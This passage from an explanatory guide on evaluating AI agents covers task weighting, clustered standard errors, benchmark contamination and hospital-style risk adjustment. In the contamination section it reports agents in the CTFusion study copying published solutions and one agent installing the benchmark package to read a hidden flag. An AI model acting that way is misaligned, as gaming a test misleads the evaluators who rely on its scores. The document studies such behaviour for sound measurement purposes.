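| Inverse square root | 1/√m | (7.7 + 20) / 47.7 | 58% |

Weighting each task equally measures how often the agent solves a task drawn at random from the evaluation. This is the right choice when users bring the repeated task as often as it appears in the evaluation. Weighting each family equally measures how often the agent solves a task drawn at random from a randomly chosen family. This is closer to what people mean when they ask how many kinds of work an agent can do.

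METR compromises by weighting each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a family of four tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks, and a family of 100 counts as much as ten. This weighting doesn't correspond to an equally natural question, but it avoids an awkward result of weighting families equally. If an evaluator treated the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified as families, equal weight per family would make the single Flask task worth 8.3% of the score, as much as all 231 Django tasks together. With the inverse square root, Flask gets 1.6% and Django 24%. With equal weight per task, they get 0.2% and 46%.

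Weighting affects some evaluations more than others. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), two ways of calculating time horizons usually agreed to within 25%, and METR thought most of the difference came from how task families were weighted. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed overly similar questions from benchmarks, accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with an uneven mix of questions but barely changed on those with an even mix. An evaluator can calculate the rate once with equal weight per task and once with equal weight per family, and publish both if they differ much.

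### Why copies overstate certainty

The usual standard error of a success rate p, √(p(1 − p)/N), assumes N independent tasks. For an 80% rate on 100 tasks, it is 4 percentage points. That is too small in the example, because 60 of the tasks share a template that the agent either can or can't solve, so their results aren't independent. If the evaluator had picked a template that the agent can't solve, the rate would have been 20%.

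Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. If 600 tasks belong to 60 families of ten and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the evaluation is as informative as about 109 independent tasks. For a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval widens from ±4 percentage points to ±9.

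When families differ in size, a clustered standard error is more convenient. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

(clustered error)² = (usual error)² + (1/N²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Each s is the score on one task, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different tasks in the same family, counted in both orders. If tasks in a family tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. In the example with 60 copies, the error rises from 4 to 12.6 points.

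Miller found large corrections on some real benchmarks. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. Its 2,500 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its ratio was 3.05. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The number of questions per passage doesn't determine the correction, so the evaluator has to calculate it from the results.

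Clustered errors are also too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50. The example has only 41, one of which contains most of the tasks, so even 12.6 points is unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard formulas for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and tests a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. Another approach is to repeatedly draw whole families at random and measure how much the rate varies, which the software package *evalci* (2026) does automatically. Kwa and colleagues resample families, then tasks within them, then runs of each task. Resampling is convenient for complicated weightings, but it can't make up for families the evaluation never included.

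Repeated runs of one task create the same problem. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, while about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. That estimate assumes that tasks of the same length have the same chance of success, so some of the extra agreement arises because equally long tasks differ in difficulty. Either way, running 100 tasks eight times each doesn't produce 800 independent results. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task first and calculating the standard error from those averages. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, running each task four times instead of once halves the variance of the rate, but more runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds in total, and any further reduction requires new tasks.

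### Signs that a model has seen a task

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark can become contaminated when published tasks and solutions enter training data, search tools or collections of prompts, or when developers adapt a system to the benchmark by testing on it repeatedly.

The most direct check is to test whether a model can reproduce a task or its solution from memory. For its February 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about each task over 15 turns. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both the fix and the details when given little more than a task's identifier. These models are old now, but the tasks have now been public for even longer. A model that fails to reproduce a solution may still have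 benefited from training on it, so this check can show contamination but can't rule it out.

Agents with web access can also look up the answer during the test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) studied this with security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Adding web search to an agent raised its success rate on an older benchmark from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published solutions, and in 63 of them the agent tried to copy the flag itself. For one puzzle, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it. Banning web search would prevent this but make the test less realistic, because human contestants search the web too.

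A more indirect sign of contamination is that systems solve a task more often than its predicted difficulty suggests. Krsteski and Meyer also use this comparison to look for faulty tasks. It is weak evidence, because their example of contamination, a Django task whose fix GPT-5.2 had reproduced for OpenAI, was only about half a standard deviation easier than the average task in its benchmark. In a normal distribution, about 30% of tasks would be at least that easy.

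The method can also miss contamination in a faulty task. Krsteski and Meyer give an example of an unexpectedly hard task, which required a parameter missing from the instructions. GPT-5.2 solved it, and in its written reasoning it referred to the Django release that introduced the parameter. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Success on such tasks is much better evidence of memorisation, because a model without prior knowledge should nearly always fail them.

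Makers of school and university tests use a related check. If a question becomes easier from one year to the next relative to the rest of the test, it may have leaked. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* for using such methods to evaluate AI. These methods would require developers to publish results for each question, since an average doesn't show which questions changed.

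### Old tasks against fresh ones

Contamination should help models on old tasks but not on new ones. *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing agents on tasks that users submit, counts a task as fresh if its author wrote it after the training cutoff of every agent in the comparison. A fresh task may still repeat an older public one, so *CoArena* also checks submissions for near-copies.

Lee and colleagues ran two agent programs with three models on 180 puzzles from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and on five contests still in progress. The success rate was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% on the live ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that contamination may have contributed to the gap. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1, are much weaker than current ones.

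But fresh tasks may be harder. Suppose a model that has memorised nothing solves 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If 70% of the old tasks and 40% of the fresh ones are easy, it will score 65% on the old set and 50% on the fresh one. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the task mix.

One remedy is to compare older and newer tasks of similar difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, did this for two agents at three levels of difficulty. The agents scored higher on older tasks in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. For example, an agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on older easy tasks and 42.1 on newer ones, but it scored 12.2 on older hard tasks and 20.1 on newer ones. With only 40 tasks in total, these results are little evidence either way about whether agents do better on older tasks.

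For this comparison, people rather than a panel of AI systems should label how difficult the tasks are. If the panel has also memorised the old tasks, matching old and fresh tasks by the panel's pass rates will hide much of the effect of memorisation.

*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, compares generations of models, so it doesn't need difficulty labels. Suppose an older model scores 60% on old tasks and 50% on fresh ones, while its successor scores 75% and 60%. The tasks are the same, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 15, possibly because the successor had seen more of the old tasks. Across nine such pairs of models from four developers, the gap changed by −1.0 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +5.0. The benchmark found no growing advantage on old tasks, but the interval is too wide to exclude a moderate one. The older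 tasks had been public for longer, but only the newer ones came with published solutions, so the effects of these two kinds of exposure may have cancelled out.

### Rewriting the tasks

The best measurement keeps the tasks the same but changes how they look. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes rewording the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near each bug. For example, the name QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. When the researchers changed the code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything that had worked still did.

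Rewriting the tasks lowered success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, and renaming had the largest effect. This alone doesn't prove memorisation, since strange names might make any code harder to follow. Chen and colleagues therefore made the same changes to tasks from March 2026, which are newer than the models. Success rates on those tasks stayed about the same, although the agents needed more steps. This answers the objection about difficulty well, because the rewriting reduced success only on tasks whose originals the models could have seen in training.

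Agents spent more than 80% of their extra steps exploring the code, which suggests that they had relied on knowing where things were. The drop isn't a measure of cheating, because that knowledge is useful to someone who works on Django. It doesn't help a company whose code has never been public, so the score on rewritten tasks is a better guide for that company. Even that score may be too high, because a model that remembers the idea behind a fix can use it when the names have changed. Three of the four models were also small, inexpensive versions, so the size of the drop may not apply to the strongest models.

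### New tasks of a familiar kind

A task can be new and still closely resemble what a model was trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues trained small models on data that included rewritten versions of some questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, at a rate of about 4 in 10,000. They had estimated this rate from near-copies of other benchmarks in real training data. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that the models had not trained on. In related experiments, the gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks. The researchers found no near-copies of MuSR itself in the real data, so the experiment shows that such exposure can raise scores, but not how much it inflated any published MuSR score.

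Developers can't easily filter out this material. Standard filters mainly detect shared strings of text, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of the near-copies that Spiesberger and colleagues had found for one programming benchmark. A new question in the style of an old benchmark may therefore be less novel than its date suggests.

Keeping tasks private helps more if they also come from different sources than the public ones. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) holds back 858 problems that resemble its 731 public ones but come from other repositories. If a model improves on the public set but not the private one, its developer has probably fitted it to the public tasks. METR also keeps most of its tasks unpublished. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for faults, and audits of public benchmarks have found many.

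For a support agent, the relevant earlier material is the company's help pages and past conversations. A manager can note when the agent last received new material and match each question that arrives afterwards to the most similar one from before that date. Staff then check a sample of pairs at each level of similarity and set a threshold above which most pairs need the same answer. Questions below the threshold count as new. Some questions above it will be wrongly labeled as familiar, such as a common question about gift cards on the day the returns policy changes. The manager should also mark as new any question whose correct answer has changed since the agent's last update.

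## Adjusting for the task mix with the methods hospitals use

An evaluator who has labelled every task can use the labels to compare systems that faced different task mixes. Comparisons between hospitals have posed the same problem for decades. A hospital that treats many frail, elderly patients will see more deaths than one that mostly replaces the knees of healthy people, even if its care is better. Risk adjustment methods correct hospitals' results for how ill their patients were. Normand and Shahian (2007) recount in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* that the public had little information about hospitals' results until 1986, when Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, released its data.

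### Building a risk model

One example with a public method is England's official measure, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI). It is an observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the number of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of leaving by the number of deaths a statistical model predicts for the same patients, based on average English results. A ratio of 1.10 means 10% more deaths than predicted.

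*Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (Campbell, Jacques and colleagues, 2012) tested possible models on 36.5 million admissions. The chosen model adjusts for the patient's diagnosis, age, sex, type of admission (emergency or planned) and a score for other illnesses. Type of admission matters a great deal, since 5.5% of emergency patients died, compared with 0.8% of those with planned admissions. The factors also have to be considered together. For example, women died slightly more often than men overall (4.5% against 4.2%) because more of the women were old, but they died less often than men at every age over 14.

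A risk model should use only facts known on admission, since care in the hospital can't change those. *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) describes an older English measure, the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR). The HSMR doesn't adjust for which operation a patient had, because that choice partly reflects the quality of care. Adjusting for a patient's other illnesses is harder, because English records didn't separate conditions present on arrival from complications that developed in hospital. The HSMR is therefore meant to count only chronic conditions.

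For a support agent, "admission" is the moment the customer's first message arrives.

| | Hospital | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Main diagnosis | Topic of the first message |
| Use | Age and sex | Customer's product, language and type of account |
| Use | Other illnesses | Other open problems on the account |
| Use | Emergency or planned admission | Whether the customer has written about this problem before |
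| Leave out | Operation performed, complications | Tools the agent used, length of the conversation, transfer to a person |

The next step is to fit a model that turns these facts into a predicted chance of the outcome. The usual choice is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of the outcome, each x is a fact about the case, and each b measures how much that fact matters. Campbell and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 138 groups of diagnoses. The current version has 144 models, and NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2026) lists a few extra facts, such as the month of admission.

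For support tickets, let x₁ be 1 if the ticket is hard and x₂ be 1 if its question is new. If b₀ is 2.44, b₁ is −3.29 and b₂ is −0.8, the predicted chance of success is 92% for an easy, familiar ticket and 30% for a hard, familiar one. It is 84% for an easy, new ticket and 16% for a hard, new one. Adding these chances over all of an agent's tickets gives its expected number of successes.

The evaluator then has to check two properties of the model. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model separates cases with different outcomes. Hospital statisticians measure it with the C statistic, also called the AUC. The SHMI model scored 0.911 across all patients but only 0.830 on average within a diagnosis group. The higher figure partly reflects differences in death rates between diagnoses, so the lower one is a better guide to how well the model separates patients with the same illness.

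A model is calibrated if its predicted chances are right on average, so that about 30% of the tickets with a predicted chance of 30% end in success. A model can discriminate well without being calibrated. If someone halved every predicted chance, the C statistic would stay the same but every observed-to-expected ratio would double. Logistic regression is automatically calibrated for each category in the data used to fit it. In the SHMI, for example, the predicted deaths in each age band add up to the actual deaths. A meaningful test of calibration therefore needs later data, or combinations of facts that the model doesn't treat separately.

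Campbell and colleagues left a fact out of their model if adding it hardly changed hospitals' ratios, even if it predicted deaths. Patients from poorer areas died more often, but adjusting for this changed no hospital's ratio by more than 5%. By contrast, adding type of admission and other illnesses to a model with only age and sex changed the ratios of about 35 hospitals by at least 5%. An evaluator of AI agents can use the same rule. If every agent gets the same share of tickets in German, the evaluator can leave language out of the model, even if German tickets are harder.

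### Direct and indirect standardisation

There are two ways to use the strata or the model. Direct standardisation applies each system's own success rates to one reference mix, which is a fixed, stated set of stratum shares. For agents A and B from the first example, a reference mix of half easy and half hard tasks gives

A: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%

B: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 35% = 65%

The adjustment reverses the order of the headline rates, which were 83% and 59%. The adjusted figures estimate how many tasks each agent would solve if both handled the same work, so a manager can compare them directly.

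Indirect standardisation keeps each system's own task mix and estimates how a reference system would have done on it. Suppose the reference is a large pool of agents that solves 92% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones.

| | Observed successes | Expected successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 830 | 900 × 0.92 + 100 × 0.30 = 858 | 0.97 |
| Agent B | 590 | 400 × 0.92 + 600 × 0.30 = 548 | 1.08 |

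A did slightly worse than the pool would have done on A's tasks, and B did better than the pool would have done on B's.

Hospitals nearly always use the indirect method, because the direct one needs a rate for every stratum. The SHMI's 138 diagnosis groups, about 20 age bands, two sexes, two main types of admission and three levels of other illness make about 33,000 combinations. The median general hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) had about 53,000 admissions a year, or fewer than two per combination, so many combinations would be empty. Comparisons of support agents may need only a few strata, and in that case an evaluator should normally prefer the direct method. But it becomes unreliable if an agent has attempted very few tasks in a stratum. If A had attempted only five hard tasks, the standard error of its 20% rate on them would be 18 percentage points,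 and half of that would carry over into its adjusted rate.

Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, propose standardising directly on predicted risk when there are many risk factors. An evaluator of agents could sort tasks into five bands by predicted chance of success, calculate each agent's actual success rate in each band, and weight those rates by each band's share of a reference task mix. The adjusted rates are comparable between agents and require only five band rates per agent.

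Measuring progress also requires a fixed reference. Suppose the pool of agents improves until it solves 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones. A's expected successes rise to 900 and its ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.92, although A hasn't changed. Bottle and colleagues describe hospitals that avoid this by calculating all their expected deaths from one past year's data. AI agents improve much faster than hospitals, so the choice of reference date matters more for them.

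### Why two ratios may not be comparable

An observed-to-expected ratio compares a system with the reference. Using these ratios to compare two systems with each other can give the wrong answer.

Suppose agents C and D both solve 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. C has the same task mix as A, and D has the same mix as B. C solves 850 tasks against an expected 858, a ratio of 0.99. D solves 600 against an expected 548, a ratio of 1.09. D looks about 10% better, although the two are equally good at both kinds of task. The ratios differ because both agents are slightly worse than the reference on easy tasks and much better on hard ones, and D's ratio gives more weight to hard tasks. Direct standardisation to the half-easy mix gives 65% for both.

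The adjustment can even recreate the reversal it was supposed to remove. If C improves to 92% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones, it is better than D at both, but its ratio is still only 1.01. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, prove that both problems are general properties of the ratio. They also cite the condition that avoids them: a provider's rates must differ from the reference rates by the same factor in every stratum.

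Agents will rarely meet that condition, because success rates can't exceed 100%. An agent that solved every task would have a ratio of 1.17 with A's mix and 1.82 with B's. Hospitals count deaths, which are rare, so their ratios can vary more. If the evaluator counts failures instead of successes, A has 170 against an expected 142, a ratio of 1.20, and B has 410 against an expected 452, a ratio of 0.91. A is therefore 3% worse than the reference when successes are counted and 20% worse when failures are. A vendor that publishes such a ratio should also publish the rate for each stratum.

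Some vendors might multiply the ratio by the overall average success rate, as hospital statisticians do, to get a "risk-adjusted rate". If that average is 70%, A gets 68% and B gets 75%. These look like directly standardised rates but have all the problems of the ratios they are calculated from.

Comparing two providers is safer if they treat similar cases. Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, studied heart bypass operations on 4,393 adults in 14 Massachusetts hospitals. Each hospital's patients overlapped enough with those of all the others combined to justify a comparison, but some pairs of hospitals treated patients too different to compare. In *What is a performance outlier?*, Shahian and Normand (2015) add that no statistical model can reliably make up for cases that one of the hospitals has never treated. A hospital with good results in low-risk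 patients may do badly with high-risk ones, and an agent that has handled only easy tickets may likewise do badly with hard ones.

NHS England likewise states in *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* that it is inappropriate to rank trusts by the ratios it publishes.

### Funnel plots and small samples

Small providers get extreme ratios by chance more often than large ones. A funnel plot allows for this by showing each provider's ratio against its expected number of outcomes, with limits on either side of 1 that narrow as the expected number grows. A ratio outside the limits is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

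For agents, the limits come from the predicted chances of success. If task i has predicted chance pᵢ and the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the number of successes is the square root of the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For A's 1,000 tasks it is 9.3, so the 95% limits for the ratio are 0.98 and 1.02, and A's ratio of 0.97 is just below the lower limit. For B's tasks the limits are 0.96 and 1.04, and B's ratio of 1.08 is well above the upper limit. With only 50 tasks in the same mix as A's, the limits would be about 0.90 and 1.10, and a ratio of 0.97 would be well within them.

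Statisticians often treat deaths as a Poisson count, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. This works for rare events, but an evaluator who used the same formula for A would get a standard deviation of 29 instead of 9.3, and limits about three times too wide.

Limits based only on chance can also be too narrow. Bottle and colleagues report that 59 of 149 English HSMRs fell outside the 99.8% limits in 2008–09. By chance alone, fewer than one would. Some of the extra variation may come from differences in care and some from patient differences the model missed, but the plot can't separate the two. Campbell and colleagues therefore widened the SHMI's limits by the amount that typical hospitals vary. They excluded the most extreme 10% at each end from that estimate, so that unusual hospitals wouldn't widen the limits enough to fall inside them. They admit that the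 10% is arbitrary. Agents need wider limits for the same reason, and because near-copies of one task tend to succeed or fail together.

With the wider limits, few hospitals fall outside the expected range. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 trusts, 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths in the year to March 2026. It puts 11 trusts above the expected range, 8 below it and 99 within it. Five of the 11 high trusts had also been high the year before, and 7 of the 8 low trusts had also been low.

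Another way to deal with small samples is shrinkage, which moves each provider's ratio towards the average by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is:

shrunk ratio = 1 + w × (ratio − 1), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true ratios across providers, and s is the standard deviation due to chance. Suppose τ is 0.05 and a new agent with A's mix solves 47 of 50 tasks, where the model expects 42.9. Its ratio is 1.10, s is 0.049 and w is about 0.5, so the shrunk ratio is 1.05. If it solves 940 of 1,000, w is 0.95 and the ratio shrinks only to 1.09. Shahian and Normand (2015) explain that shrinkage produces more accurate estimates and fewer false alarms, especially in small samples.

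Shrinkage assumes that the average is a sensible guess for a new provider before any results are in. This is doubtful for AI, because a new model from a leading laboratory is probably better than the average agent now in use, and shrinking its ratio towards that average would understate its performance. An evaluator could instead shrink the ratio towards that of recent models of the same class. Shrinkage works better for estimating how one agent performs at many small clients, because the agent is the same at each and the clients' average is a reasonable starting point.

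Shahian and Normand also recommend calculating each hospital's expected deaths from a model fitted to all the other hospitals. Otherwise a large hospital is partly compared with itself, which moves its ratio towards 1. The same would happen to a vendor that handled most of the conversations in the reference pool.

### Risk factors with different meanings

Adjustment assumes that a risk factor carries the same risk in every hospital. If it doesn't, adjusting can make a comparison less fair. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) attributes this point to the health researcher Nicholl and calls the mistaken assumption the "constant risk fallacy".

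In their example, two hypothetical hospitals have identical patients and provide identical care. Each admits 7,000 patients, 1,000 at each of seven levels of other illness, and 1,500 of them die. One hospital records every illness correctly, so the model predicts 1,500 deaths and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1.00. The other often fails to record other illnesses, which makes its patients look healthier than they are. The model therefore predicts only 743 deaths, and the ratio is 2.02. The raw death counts were a fair comparison, but the adjusted ratios make the second hospital look twice as deadly as the first.

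Mohammed and colleagues then examined four real hospitals in the English Midlands and found two unsafe risk factors in the HSMR. The first was the score for other illnesses, which depended on how thoroughly hospitals filled in their records. As the records became more complete, the problem shrank. The second was emergency admission. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from 10% to 20%, so some hospitals were admitting more people who weren't very ill. The model treated these patients as typical emergencies, which raised those hospitals' expected deaths and lowered their ratios.

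Analysts can test for this problem statistically by adding terms to the model that let each risk factor have a different effect in each hospital. Large differences in effect between hospitals are a warning, although they can also come from real differences in care. Mohammed and colleagues also give a simpler rule of thumb, which is that a factor is at risk of this problem if its recorded value would change when the same patient went to a different hospital, as age and sex would not.

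*Monitoring mortality*, the HSMR team's reply (Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, 2009), accepts that recording errors affect the ratios but argues that the size of the effect is what matters. It objects that the example is extreme and uses artificial data. This is fair, but large effects do occur in practice. In August 2024, NHS England withheld the figures for the Royal Surrey hospital trust because many of its records lacked secondary diagnoses, which had made its ratio "highly misleading", according to NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2024). When a hospital in King's Lynn had about 1,600 deaths against an expected 1,255, its medical director blamed a coding backlog, according to QOSHE's *Norfolk hospital disputes data* (2026), but the ratio alone can't show whether she was right.

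The equivalent for AI agents is a difficulty label that companies apply differently, which can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose two companies use the same agent, and each has 500 easy and 500 hard tickets. The agent performs like the reference and solves 610 tickets at each company. The first company labels every ticket correctly, so its ratio is 1.00. Staff at the second are more cautious and label 200 of the easy tickets as hard. Its expected successes fall to 300 × 0.92 + 700 × 0.30 = 486, and its ratio rises to 1.26.

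Agents have an advantage here, because one person or program can label tickets from every company by the same rule. Hospitals could do something similar with measurements. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes a model that predicts deaths from routine blood tests and vital signs. One hospital may label an unconscious stroke patient "stroke" and another may write "fainting", but the patient's blood test would normally give the same result in both. A central classifier that labels tickets from their first messages is less objective than a blood test. It may, for example, judge German tickets less accurately than English ones, so evaluators should check it against human labels at each company separately.

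The rule for which cases count can matter more than the risk factors. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospitals' adjusted death rates from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with rates based on careful chart reviews. The correlation was 0.91 when the researchers identified sepsis cases from the charts and took only the risk factors from the hospitals' codes, but 0.09, or almost no relationship, when they also used the codes to identify the cases. A company that adjusts an agent's rate on "refund disputes" should therefore first check that every office defines a refund dispute the same way.

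### Severity and the spectrum effect

Even consistent labels can miss important differences. According to the Health and Social Care Information Centre's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2015), the SHMI model doesn't include how severe a patient's condition is, because the national data don't record it. Two patients with pneumonia may count as equally ill even if one walked in and the other arrived unconscious.

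The effect can be large. Suppose the stratum of hard tickets contains moderately hard ones, of which the reference agent solves 50%, and very hard ones, of which it solves 10%. The two kinds are equally common in the reference pool, so the reference rate is 30%. At a bank where 80% of the hard tickets are very hard, an agent just as good as the reference would solve 18%, giving it a ratio of 0.60 for hard tickets. Better labels would correct this, and so would a direct comparison with another agent at the same bank.

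Severity also affects the accuracy of diagnostic tests, which is known as the spectrum effect. For example, a test that detected 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones would detect 86% of all cancers in a hospital where 80% were advanced, but only 59% in a screening programme where 20% were advanced. No single detection rate therefore describes the test in every setting.

AI judges that decide whether an agent succeeded are tests of this kind. Suppose a judge accepts all correct answers and rejects 95% of the obviously wrong ones and 50% of the subtly wrong ones. If 80% of a weak agent's errors are obvious, the judge will wrongly pass 14% of its failures. If only 20% of a stronger agent's errors are obvious, the judge will pass 41%. If the weak agent really succeeds 50% of the time and the stronger one 70%, they will score 57% and 82%. This may partly explain why the Remote Labor Index's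 AI judge, tuned on older models, passed too many projects by newer ones. Adjusting for task mix doesn't remove this error, so the evaluator has to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each agent, and preferably within each stratum.

### The dispute over mortality ratios

Some researchers think hospitals shouldn't be judged by adjusted death rates. In *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, Lilford and Pronovost (2010) argue that only about one in 20 hospital deaths is preventable. If that is right, a hospital with twice as many preventable deaths as average would have a ratio of only about 1.05. Yet ratios vary by about 60% across British hospitals, so most of the variation probably has other causes. Lilford and Pronovost add that hospitals tend to be good at some things and bad at others, which one overall number can't show.

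Defenders of the HSMR present it as a screening tool, and their best example is the Mid Staffordshire trust. Its HSMR for 2005–06 was 127, or 27% more deaths than expected. The trust's official ratings, which relied largely on self-assessment, rose to "good" in both categories. Reports of high mortality helped prompt an investigation in 2008, which found that poor care had led to unnecessary deaths. Bottle and colleagues, whose research unit gets most of its funding from the company that publishes the HSMR, conclude that it can help identify poor hospitals when used alongside other measures.

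Lilford and Pronovost reply that investigators might have found equally bad care elsewhere if they had looked as hard, and that a public investigation is itself a punishment. Campbell and colleagues similarly say of their own indicator that learning whether a high ratio means poor care would also require investigating hospitals with low ratios. Fierce Healthcare's *Common mortality measure doesn't reflect preventable hospital deaths* describes a later British study that looked more widely. Reviewers of patients' case notes judged 3.6% of deaths avoidable, and the study found no significant association between a hospital's share of avoidable deaths and its ratio.

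Adjusted rates also depend on the model used. For *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates*, Massachusetts gave four vendors the same data on 2.5 million discharges. Normand, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Mixed messages*, 2010) that "four different methods yielded four different results", and the team recommended none of the methods.

The critics have the better evidence on whether a ratio measures the quality of care. Mid Staffordshire shows that a high ratio can point to a real problem, but one case is little evidence of how often a high ratio is a false alarm. NHS England takes a position close to a compromise, calling a high ratio a "smoke alarm" that requires investigation and saying that a normal or low one doesn't show that care is good.

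A falling ratio needs the same caution. Mid Staffordshire's ratio fell from a peak of 138 in early 2006, even though its crude death rate rose slightly until early 2008. Expected deaths rose more over that period, partly because the hospital recorded more illnesses per patient. Anyone who sees an agent's ratio improve should check whether its successes rose or its expected successes fell.

The argument about preventable deaths is weaker for AI agents, because when an agent fails a sound task that other agents solve, the failure usually reflects a limitation of the agent. The argument applies more strongly when most failures are outside the agent's control, for instance because a benchmark's hardest tasks are broken or a company's systems are often offline.

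Lilford and Pronovost would rather check whether staff followed good practice, such as giving the right drug before an operation. This also works well for AI agents. A company can check its logs to see whether an agent looked up the order before promising a refund, and a failed check shows what to fix. The checks should cover only necessary steps, because an agent may solve a problem in an unusual but legitimate way.

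### Rerunning the tasks

Hospitals have no better option than adjustment, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done at another hospital. An AI evaluator can often give both agents the same task. If A has seen few hard tasks, the evaluator can run it on 200 of B's hard tasks, which costs money but requires no assumptions about how risk factors affect outcomes. The rerun also gives each agent a rate in every stratum, which makes direct standardisation possible.

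Researchers have good reason to prefer this to statistical adjustment. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four strategies for adjusting comparisons of patients who had not been randomly assigned to treatments, and none adequately removed the bias.

Live conversations are harder to rerun. A customer's second message depends on the agent's first answer, so a recorded conversation stops being realistic as soon as the new agent answers differently. An agent that issues refunds also can't repeat its work on real accounts. The evaluator can use a copy of the company's systems and a simulated customer, but then has to check that the simulation is realistic. For a live queue, assigning new tickets to A and B at random is usually better, and it also balances severity and any other property that nobody recorded.

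Risk adjustment is still necessary when the evaluator can't run a controlled comparison. A buyer comparing two vendors' published rates can't rerun their customers' conversations, and a manager comparing this year's agent with last year's may find that the old model is no longer available. The evaluator should then look for tasks that both systems attempted, perhaps a few hundred. If the adjusted rates predict the difference between the systems on those tasks, they are more credible for the remaining tasks.

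## Preventing gaming by case selection

Risk adjustment works best when nobody changes the cases or the labels to look good. Once a rate affects someone's income or reputation, they can raise it without doing better work by taking easier cases, recording cases as harder than they are, or dropping failures from the count. Users who delegate only the tasks they expect to work also distort rates, usually without meaning to. Most of the evidence on what happens when people choose the cases they are judged on comes from hospitals and employment services.

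### Taking easier cases

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The rates were risk-adjusted, which in theory protects surgeons who operate on very ill patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives reasons why surgeons might avoid such patients anyway. A surgeon can see signs of danger that the risk model leaves out. A few unlucky deaths can also hurt a surgeon's reputation far more than a few lucky survivals help it.

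Dranove and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before. Between 1990 and 1994, this cost fell by 7.0% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and rose by 0.1% in all other states. They used heart attack patients as a check, because hospitals can't easily turn away an emergency. Those patients' earlier costs rose by similar amounts in the two states (8.5%) and elsewhere (9.4%), so elderly heart patients in the two states had not become healthier overall. After adjusting for the type of hospital, they estimated that report cards shifted bypass surgery towards patients who were, on average, about 4–5% less ill by this measure.

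The death rate within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. It did not fall among heart attack patients, a group that includes people surgeons turned away. The sickest of these patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, did worse, and the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4%.

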